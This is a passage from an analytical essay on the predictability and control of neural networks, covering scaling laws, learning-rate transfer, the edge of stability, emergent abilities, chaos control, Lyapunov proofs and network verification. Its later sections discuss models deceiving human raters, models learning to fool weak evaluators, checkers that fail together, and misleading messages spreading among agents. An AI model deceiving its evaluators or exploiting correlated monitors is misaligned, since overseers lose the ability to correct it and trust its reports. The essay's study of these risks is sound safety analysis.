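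Some, but not all, of this disagreement arose because the fitting software had not found the best constants. In artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Delphi's forecast succeeded despite this ambiguity, but the next developer still faces it. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a method that calculates the full range of predictions from all the good fits, so a developer would at least know how uncertain the forecast is.

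A common way of choosing the small models makes the problem worse. Suppose that every model gets exactly 20 tokens per weight and that α and β are equal. The formula then becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α,

so the data determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. A forecaster can still predict bigger models with 20 tokens per weight, but not what happens at 100. The real exponents are close enough for this to matter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 small models and found that more varied combinations of size and data gave better predictions in 97 per cent of comparisons. Of 24 published studies whose designs they could check, 13 varied the ratio too little by their standard, though most missed it by less than a factor of four.

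*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and those derived from small models unreliable. The good forecasts came from developers who kept the training recipe fixed as they enlarged the model. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) supports this explanation. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, but only if the training settings had grown in the right way with the model, so engineers have to maintain part of the regularity.

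### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The most important of these settings is the learning rate, the size of the step by which training adjusts the weights. Training takes too long if the learning rate is too small and fails if it is too large. Developers can't afford to try dozens of values on their largest model, so they want to find the best value on a small one and reuse it.

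Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width, called the maximal update parametrisation or μP. When a unit adds up inputs from d other units, the random starting weights partly cancel, so giving them a variance of 1/d keeps the total about the same size at any width, as in the theory of starting weights for deep networks. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each weight moves by about the learning rate, the total moves by about d times as much. The learning rate should therefore shrink in proportion as the width grows. A rate of 0.004 that works with 256 units per layer becomes 0.00025 with 4,096.

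According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the original experiments found settings on a model with 40 million weights and reused them on one with 6.7 billion. The search took only 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. Designers derive these settings, like the starting weights, from a property they want the whole network to have. Here, the property is that each training step should change the network's signals by about the same amount at any width.

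The theory behind μP only partly explains why the rule works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a constant value as networks get wider, but only for networks with linear units. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of realistic training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, keeps the changes comparable across widths. They could replace most of μP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, with one change, the standard set-up transfers settings about as well as μP.

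Training runs also get longer as models get wider. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirms that the learning rate carries over between widths, but finds that longer training needs a smaller one. Delphi's recipe corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This correction alone divides the largest model's learning rate by about five.

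### The edge of stability

The learning rate also determines where training goes. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. Training by gradient descent repeatedly takes a step downhill. Near the bottom of a valley, the height is about ½Sw², where w is the distance from the lowest point and S is the curvature, which is larger for a narrower valley. The slope there is Sw, so with a learning rate η a step leads to

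w′ = w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w.

The distance from the bottom of the valley shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature S must be below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step crosses the valley and ends half as far up the other side. At 250, each step ends one and a half times as far away, so the steps keep growing.

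In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the greatest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near this limit while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. An engineer might have expected training to stay well below the limit or to fail.

The edge of stability concerns how the weights respond to training, whereas the edge of chaos concerns how a network with fixed weights responds to small differences in its input. In the simple valley, steps above the limit send the weights off to infinity rather than into bounded, chaotic movement. Gradient descent reaches the edge of stability by itself, but designers have to choose starting weights that put a deep network at the edge of chaos.

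A landscape with two directions shows what holds the curvature there. Let x be the position across a valley and y the position along it, and let the loss be g(y) + ½S(y)x². Suppose the valley floor slopes down in the direction in which the valley narrows. Training moves along the floor until S passes 2/η, and then x starts to swing from side to side. If the average of x² is v, the swings add ½S(y)v to the average loss. This extra loss is larger where the valley is narrower, so it pushes training back towards the wider part. The two pushes balance when

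v = −2g′/S′,

where g′ and S′ are the rates at which the floor and the curvature change along the valley. If the floor drops by 1 for every unit of distance and the curvature rises by 50, v is 0.04, so the swings reach about 0.2 on either side. A real network has many more directions, so it can go on reducing its loss in those that don't raise the curvature.

This calculation gives the size of the swings without tracking each one. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) applied the idea to training as a whole. A central flow is a smooth path that heads downhill but never enters the region where the curvature exceeds 2/η. The original derivation was informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a more rigorous one for landscapes with very steep-sided valleys, where the fast swings separate from the slow progress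 that the central flow describes.

Central flows are a form of coarse-graining because they give a law for the average path of training without tracking the oscillations around it, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld's projections gave a law for blocks without tracking individual cells. Researchers still have to calculate the path step by step from the actual loss landscape, so the analysis explains how training behaves but doesn't predict what the finished network will be able to do.

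### The fractal boundary

Analysis of this kind can't settle every question about training. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein studied the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes the set-up. His networks had one layer of 16 hidden units and 272 weights. He trained one for every point on a fine grid of settings, such as the learning rates of the two layers, and recorded whether the loss converged or diverged. Then he enlarged a small piece of the boundary and repeated the process.

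The boundaries never became smooth and still showed new detail when magnified more than ten billion times. They had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98, where a smooth curve has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2.

The boundary's dimension determines how much a more precise setting helps. If an engineer can control the settings only to within a small margin m, the share of settings whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to m^(2−dimension). Ten times the precision makes this share ten times smaller if the boundary is smooth (dimension 1), 2.8 times smaller if the dimension is 1.55, as Sohl-Dickstein found in one case, and less than 5 per cent smaller if it is 1.98.

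So for some settings, nobody can tell whether training will work without trying it. This is evidence for Loosemore's view, but the unpredictability doesn't depend on the complexity he had in mind. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries without a network, by adding a small cosine ripple to a simple loss. The problem is also limited to settings near the boundary, so a developer whose learning rate is well inside the region where training succeeds can predict that it will succeed.

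### Sudden abilities

Developers care about loss mainly as a sign of what a model can do, but forecasts of specific abilities are much weaker than forecasts of loss. Deep Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022, in a passage quoted by *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that performance is predictable in general but on a specific task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and large models have them, so that nobody could predict them by extending the trend from smaller models. In one example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

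In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, it gives a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Many of the jumps disappeared with scores that gave partial credit.

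Scoring doesn't explain all of the sudden jumps in performance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random starts and found that, on some tasks, the results fell into two groups. The odds of landing in the better group changed smoothly with size. The pattern remained when they measured loss instead of right and wrong answers. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, the others score 10 per cent, and the odds of success rise from 5 to 30 to 60 per cent as models grow. The average score then rises from 14 to 34 to 58 per cent, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump from 10 to 90. A law for the odds may exist, but it wouldn't predict the result of a single expensive run.

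In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that both sides were using the wrong idea of emergence. Melanie Mitchell had also led the 1993 test of Packard's result. The three point out that most of the roughly 100 papers in a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), equate emergence with a sudden appearance. In physics, they say, emergence means that a simpler description becomes available which predicts the system's behaviour without the details, as the laws of fluids do without tracking molecules. They cite Israeli and Goldenfeld for this definition and add that it doesn't require a jump.

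Krakauer and colleagues require more than a high score as evidence of emergence. Researchers would also have to find a simpler description inside the network and show that the network uses it. One candidate for such a description is the internal representation of the board formed by a small model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. But later work suggested that this representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it was weak. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive but incomplete.

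They also distinguish systems such as fluids, whose structure arises from simple parts, from systems such as brains and language models, which take in a great deal of structure from their surroundings. An ability is less surprising in a model if it was already present in the training text. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't help a developer predict which abilities the model will pick up. Their standard concerns how to explain an ability, whereas the dispute over jumps was about whether anyone could have forecast it.

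### Forecasting particular abilities now

Developers have used Schaeffer and colleagues' point to forecast test scores. Marin first predicts how much probability a future model will give to the right answers on a test, which changes smoothly with the amount of computing. It then converts that probability into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Among the smaller Delphi models, scores stay near the level of guessing while the underlying probabilities improve, so the scores alone show no trend to extrapolate. Marin uses this method to forecast results on a general-knowledge exam, a programming test and a set of school mathematics problems.

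*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the two-step method on the Delphi models. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but when the researchers left out enough of the larger models, the first step became inaccurate, which made the forecasts inaccurate too. They also found that the underlying measure changes much less regularly in models trained further after the first stage, as chatbots are. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often a model solves problems were useful if they started from models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing. Delphi's forecast of the loss covered a much larger gap in computing.

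*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed earlier results and concluded that, more often than not, performance on a single task didn't follow a predictable law. On some tasks it rose and fell, and on others it showed no trend or a sudden jump. Changing the training text or the details of the test could also change the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that better measurement may solve some of these problems. Even then, developers could forecast only the abilities that someone has written a test for.

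### Steady trends and surprised forecasters

Combining many tests gives a smoother trend. The research organisation Epoch AI merges benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But Epoch AI also reports, in "AI capabilities progress has sped up", that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

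Experts have made the same kind of mistake. "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...", a 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, says recent benchmark results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with good forecasting records. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scores predictions made that January. One prediction, for the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, was clearly too low by early March.

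The index can be steady even when experts are surprised, because Epoch AI calculates it after the results are in, and averaging hides the tests on which models did unexpectedly well or badly. The index also can't be used to predict what a model with a higher score will be able to do. Even checking such predictions can be hard. The same forecaster had predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided that events had refuted this, and then looked more closely and found the case ambiguous. Predictions of the loss don't have this problem, because everybody can agree on its value.

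### Loosemore's forecast

The builders of large models have largely followed Loosemore's advice to experiment. They compare designs by training them, let the training procedure find the weights, and fit scaling laws to measurements. So their success doesn't refute his warning about researchers who refuse to experiment, but it does count against Landgrebe and Smith, who thought that experiment couldn't succeed either.

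Loosemore was less accurate about what the experiments would find. He expected the search to cover many different mechanisms, stay close to the human mind, and turn up ingredients that no engineer would think of including. Instead, builders enlarged one family of designs whose units multiply, add and apply a simple function. Simple units fit his account, because he had described complex systems as collections of "more or less identical" elements, each "relatively simple". But he also thought that engineers who built a tidy machine would never reach the human level, because they would leave out the strange ingredients.

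He could answer that training, which is a guided search, put the missing ingredient into the weights, so the engineers never had to find it themselves. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who tried to trace how a model produces its answers and could describe its mechanisms faithfully only with an enormous diagram of causes.

Scaling laws fit his theory better than they may seem to. He denied only that people could derive the regularities of complex systems from the local rules, not that such regularities exist, and researchers found these laws by measurement. But he did not expect the regularities to be so smooth that researchers could use measurements on small models to forecast the loss of one with 300 times the compute. The rule for learning rates and the exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues derived contradict the strongest version of his claim, although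 each covers only a narrow aspect of a model's behaviour. His view has held up better for particular abilities, since developers still find out what most new models can do by training and testing them.

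## Whether a system can be controlled without being predicted

The difficulty of predicting a language model's abilities would matter less if developers could still control what the model does. Loosemore thought his argument ruled out the strongest form of control, which is an absolute guarantee that an AI will be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. He called it a "vital corollary" that nobody can give this guarantee if the systems that work are complex.

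Loosemore first applied the corollary to his opponents' method, writing that a guarantee was impossible "the way you are trying to do it". In the next sentence he ruled out guarantees for complex minds altogether. This broader claim doesn't follow from the global-local disconnect, which concerns deriving the regularities that a system will show. A guarantee only has to exclude some outcomes, and people can often do that without knowing which of the others will occur, as with the speed limit on patterns in the Game of Life.

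People can sometimes steer a system they can't fully predict. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind or guarantee a time of arrival, but can hold a course by watching the compass and adjusting the rudder. Chaotic systems are especially hard to control this way, because any error the operator leaves uncorrected grows exponentially.

### Controlling a chaotic map

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep a chaotic system close to a periodic orbit by making small changes to one setting. The region such a system moves through typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits. A system that started exactly on one would follow it forever, but the smallest error carries it away. An operator picks the most useful orbit, waits until the system comes close to it, and then adjusts the setting at every step to keep the system there.

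The logistic map at r = 3.9 shows how this works. Its simplest orbit is a fixed point, a population that stays the same from year to year. Solving x = r·x(1 − x) puts it at 1 − 1/r = 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744. Let d be this year's deviation from the fixed point and δ a small change in r. Next year's deviation is then approximately

d′ = −1.9·d + 0.191·δ.

The factor −1.9 is the slope of the curve at the fixed point. Without control, the deviation nearly doubles each year and switches sides. The factor 0.191 is x(1 − x) at the fixed point, which is how much next year's population rises for each unit added to r. The operator wants d′ to be zero and therefore chooses

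δ = (1.9/0.191)·d ≈ 10·d.

Suppose the population is 0.75, which is about 0.0064 too high. If the operator does nothing, next year's population will be 0.731, about 0.012 too low. If the operator raises r by 0.064, the population will be 0.7432, only 0.0004 too low. Applying the rule again the following year leaves an error of about one millionth.

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses this rule but limits changes in r to 0.08, so the operator can act only when the population is within about 0.008 of the fixed point. If the population spread its time evenly over its range, it would enter this window about once in 55 years. In a simulation of oscillators driven by the map, the researchers switched the control on at step 50 and off at step 400. The motion became regular nearly 70 steps after they switched it on, and chaos returned about 54 steps after they switched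 it off. The second delay is about what we would expect if only the computer's rounding error remained, since an error of 10⁻¹⁶ that grows 1.9-fold at each step takes about 55 steps to reach 0.2.

The operator needs to forecast the population only one year ahead, not 20, because a new measurement then replaces the forecast. The operator doesn't need the equations either. Ott and colleagues explained how to estimate the position of the orbit, and the numbers in the approximation, from past measurements. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to control a physical system without a model of it.

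Chaos can even make a system easier to control. Small adjustments to a system in a stable cycle can change the cycle only slightly, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) also notes. But a chaotic system passes close to many different orbits, so equally small adjustments can switch it from one to another.

The method has two main weaknesses. First, the waiting time grows as the permitted adjustments shrink. In the logistic map, halving the limit on adjustments halves the window and roughly doubles the average wait. Second, noise can interrupt control. With a limit of 0.08, a single random shock of more than about 0.008 can push the population out of the window, and the wait begins again. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* studies such escapes in the map at r = 3.8. Control is guaranteed to last only if the shocks can never exceed a known size. Otherwise, the operator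 can only estimate statistically how long it will last.

In 2005 Yudkowsky asked Loosemore for one useful technical result from chaos theory. The result above was already 15 years old by then, but it would not have helped Loosemore, because it shows what people can do with an unpredictable system.

### Proving stability without solving the equations

The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who gave his name to the exponent, also found a way to prove that a system is stable without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state, and the number is lowest at the state the designer wants. If the system's rules never let the number rise, a system that starts near that state stays near it.

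A swinging pendulum with friction is a simple example. Let a be its angle from the vertical and v the rate at which the angle changes. In suitable units, v changes at the rate −sin a − c·v, where c is the strength of the friction. The pendulum's energy is

V = ½v² + (1 − cos a).

The rate of change of V is v times the rate of change of v, plus v·sin a, which comes from the second part of V. The two terms containing sin a cancel, leaving −c·v². This is never positive, so the energy never rises. A pendulum released from rest at 60 degrees starts with an energy of 0.5, so it can never swing beyond 60 degrees on either side. We can prove this without calculating where the pendulum will be at any particular moment.

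The same technique works for systems with a very large number of parts. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that each have the value 1 or −1. The units update one at a time. Each adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the connection weights, and takes the sign of the total, or keeps its value if the total is zero. Every connection has the same weight in both directions. Hopfield gave the network an energy,

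E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different units. If a unit's total is h, it flips only when its value and h have opposite signs, and the flip lowers the energy by 2|h|. The network has a finite number of states and can't return to one it has left, because that would require the energy to rise. It must therefore stop changing.

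This proof holds for any number of units and any weights, but it requires the weight between two units to be the same in both directions. The random network that Sompolinsky and his colleagues analysed doesn't meet this condition and can become chaotic.

The proof that a Hopfield network will stop shows that guarantees are possible for a system of many nonlinear, interacting units, although such a network isn't a mind and the proof doesn't identify the state in which it will stop. A guarantee may also restrict the design, since the designer must give the network a structure that makes the proof possible. There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function, so a designer who builds first and looks for a proof afterwards may never find one. This is a practical reason for Yudkowsky's demand that people understand an intelligent machine before they build it.

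### What is missing for a language model

The control method of Ott and colleagues requires a known target, a way to measure deviation from it, and a model that is accurate near it. A Lyapunov proof of stability also requires a known target and a measure of distance from it, but the model must hold throughout the region that the proof covers.

Engineers do have a good local model of a language model, because they can calculate how a small change in any weight will affect any score computed from the network's output. Training relies on this calculation much as the operator of the logistic map relies on the approximation near the fixed point.

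The target is much harder to specify. "Do not deceive the user" doesn't correspond to a known region in the space of possible texts or of the network's internal activity. The same sentence may be honest in one conversation and misleading in another, depending on the facts and on what the user already believes, and nobody has a formula for measuring how deceptive a conversation is.

Developers therefore use a substitute, such as scores from human raters, and training steers the model towards high scores. If a reply deceives the raters, its measured error is small and training does little to correct it. A faulty gauge has a similar effect on the logistic map. If the gauge reads 0.001 too high, the operator's rule holds the population about 0.002 above the fixed point. Because the population is steady, the control appears to work even though the value is wrong.

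Guaranteeing that a system avoids an unwanted behaviour can be easy when people can define that behaviour exactly. For example, a short program that deletes a listed phrase from every reply ensures that no user will see that phrase, however complex the model is. But the model can express the same idea in other words, and the idea doesn't define a precise set of texts for the program to delete. This lack of an exact definition is the obstacle to a useful guarantee here, and it would also be an obstacle with a linear model.

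### What people can prove about neural networks

Formal verification attempts to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a given set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the most widely studied property is local robustness. For example, a network that correctly recognises a picture of a cat must also answer "cat" for every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many such pictures to try.

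A verification tool instead starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. The calculated range always contains the true one but may be much wider. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If a third unit adds these results, adding their ranges gives −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. Better tools avoid this by carrying formulas in terms of the original inputs from layer to layer, so that x₂ cancels.

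ReLU units cause another difficulty, because their response bends at zero. If a unit's total could be positive or negative, the tool can enclose the bent response between two straight lines, which is quick but widens the range. It can also split the problem into a positive and a negative case, so that the response is straight in each. Fifty such units may produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. The tools are still useful because many practical problems need far fewer splits.

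An annual competition measures the progress of tools that verify neural networks. The number of teams rose from 8 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours, so a set of 100 problems allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes each.

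The networks in the competition vary greatly in size. The networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, have only 300 hidden units each. The properties checked for them concern physical quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so people can state directly what the network must not do. Other problems use image classifiers, including a vision transformer, which applies the design used in language models to images.

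Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that graphics processor memory is a practical limit on analysing larger networks. By dividing the work between two processors, they calculated ranges for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights. This tested memory use, and a network with one hidden layer is much easier to analyse than a deep one. They also completed a proof for a ResNet that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. One way of dividing the work made the ranges much looser in deeper networks. With six layers of 256 units, some bounds differed by more than 700 from those calculated on one processor. They were still valid, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

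A successful proof covers only one picture and slight variations of it, so the next picture needs its own proof. Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 2026 the organisers accepted some counterexamples that violated the property only if allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, but didn't let them overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

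### Proofs about language models

A language model can receive too many different texts to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only submit texts to a model and look at its responses. In the worst case, the verifier must try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all the texts that fit a given pattern.

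A verifier that reads the weights can avoid testing each text, but it must handle attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Attention multiplies activities together, which makes their ranges harder to track. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools that always give a definite answer if they have enough time scale poorly to attention layers. One method based on tracking sets of possible activities proved intractable for a model the size of BERT, a 2018 Google model that is tiny by current standards.

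Designers could instead limit how much any change in the input can affect the output. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the whole network can multiply it by at most 2³⁰, or about a billion. That limit is too loose to be useful, and tightening it means making every layer less sensitive. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that training with such limits reduces accuracy and still guarantees stability only for very small changes. A language model has to be sensitive to some small changes, since adding the word "not" to an instruction should alter the response.

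*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a proof at the scale of GPT-2 for the task of closing a quotation with the right mark. The proof covers a specially constructed version of the network, not the mechanism that the original model had learned. It applies only to a declared set of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set. It also covers an exact mathematical version of the network, which may differ slightly from what the hardware computes. The result is a guarantee about a transformer, but it is very far from a guarantee that a model will act in people's interests.

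### When small differences add up

An agent is a language model that takes actions and reads the results, so each choice affects the input for the next. Suppose a trivial change to its instructions has a 2 per cent chance of altering each choice. Over 50 choices, the chance that at least one changes is about 64 per cent, and after that the runs with and without the change may have little in common. This resembles chaos, but the divergence does no harm if both runs end well. Two agents may repair the same program in different ways, and their supervisor needs to know how often such repairs fail, but does not need to predict how an agent will make them.

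Testing can provide this kind of statistical law. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails in no more than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure. Loosemore allowed for this sort of evidence when he distinguished "other indications of Friendliness" from absolute guarantees. But the result applies only to the mixture of tasks in the test. Even if real users bring the same mixture, an agent that runs a million times a day could still fail 100 of those times.

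The calculation also assumes that runs don't affect one another, which may be wrong for agents that exchange messages. Suppose each misleading message leads to 0.8 further misleading messages on average. One misleading message then produces an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, counting itself. If the average rises to 0.95, the total is 20, and above 1 the error can spread through much of the group. Tests of single agents can't measure this average, because it depends on which agents read which messages and how they respond.

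### The safety argument from complex systems

Some safety researchers think interactions like these should shape the whole approach to safety. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects, and argues that safety strategies must account for the properties of such systems. For example, when a city builds new roads to relieve traffic congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers and the jams return.

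Supporters of this approach apply it both to trained networks and to the organisations that build them. They argue that checking a network's parts separately misses what the parts do together, and that accidents usually have several contributing causes. They therefore put less trust in a single technical solution and more in conditions that have made other dangerous technologies safer, such as a strong safety culture. They also recommend pursuing several lines of research at once.

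The argument is strongest where safety measures can fail together. Suppose two programs check an agent's work and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model and make identical mistakes, the rate remains one in 100. A developer who tests each checker separately would get the same results in both cases.

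The case for spreading research is less straightforward. Spreading the work makes sense if each approach brings smaller gains as more people join it, or if early results will show which approach deserves more support. Supporters compare it to an investor's portfolio, but investors diversify to reduce variation in their returns, often by accepting a lower average. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe wants the greatest reduction in its probability, even if that means concentrating on one approach.

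Another recommendation is to start training with the best available evaluators, so that successful deception would require a large, sudden change in a model's behaviour. If developers start with careless evaluators and improve them gradually, a model may learn to fool the first ones and then become better at deception as the evaluators improve. Supporters compare this to low doses of antibiotics, which let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. Critics answer that no human evaluator will be good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers. Both sides accept that how well people can measure a model's errors limits how well training can steer it.

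None of this shows that analysis must fail. Goetz responds to the claim that reduction is inadequate for complex systems by arguing that reduction also works with nonlinear equations and statistics. Scaling laws are evidence that some properties of trained networks are regular enough to forecast. The safety argument depends only on the weaker claim that testing parts separately can miss important interactions.

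### Doubts about the field's methods

A more basic objection is that the study of complex systems may offer little beyond warnings. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue with Nora_Ammann, habryka said this way of thinking was usually "a trap". He had spent a lot of time on some of the field's work and concluded that its authors weren't really claiming anything. He asked for examples of success and for a shared method that would let researchers build on one another's results.

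Ammann agreed that some of the work lacked substance but said that the better work shares a set of mathematical tools, including network science, dynamical systems and control theory. She also hoped that principles of intelligent behaviour found in existing systems would apply to future AI systems that nobody can study yet. The method of Ott and colleagues supports her claim about tools, since it gives exact instructions and an operator can check whether they work. It doesn't support her hope about intelligence, because an operator can hold a population at 0.744 without a theory of minds.

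During the dialogue, habryka looked into one claimed success, an index of economic complexity that supposedly predicts countries' growth much better than standard measures. He suspected that the comparison was unfair, but found no convincing refutation and became somewhat more favourable. Ammann conceded that the field had fewer visible successes than she would have expected, and lowered her estimate of its promise a little. She suggested that other fields absorb its methods once they succeed, so people stop associating them with complex systems. That may be true, but it makes the field's record hard to judge, because supporters could claim almost any successful mathematical model as their own.

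As an alternative, habryka proposed training large neural networks to predict complex systems directly. Researchers could retrain a network on the same data and compare its predictions, which they can't do with a human expert. Ammann worried about predictions that change the events they describe, as a trusted forecast of attendance at El Farol does. In reply, habryka said retraining would at least let researchers study that effect and put limits on it.
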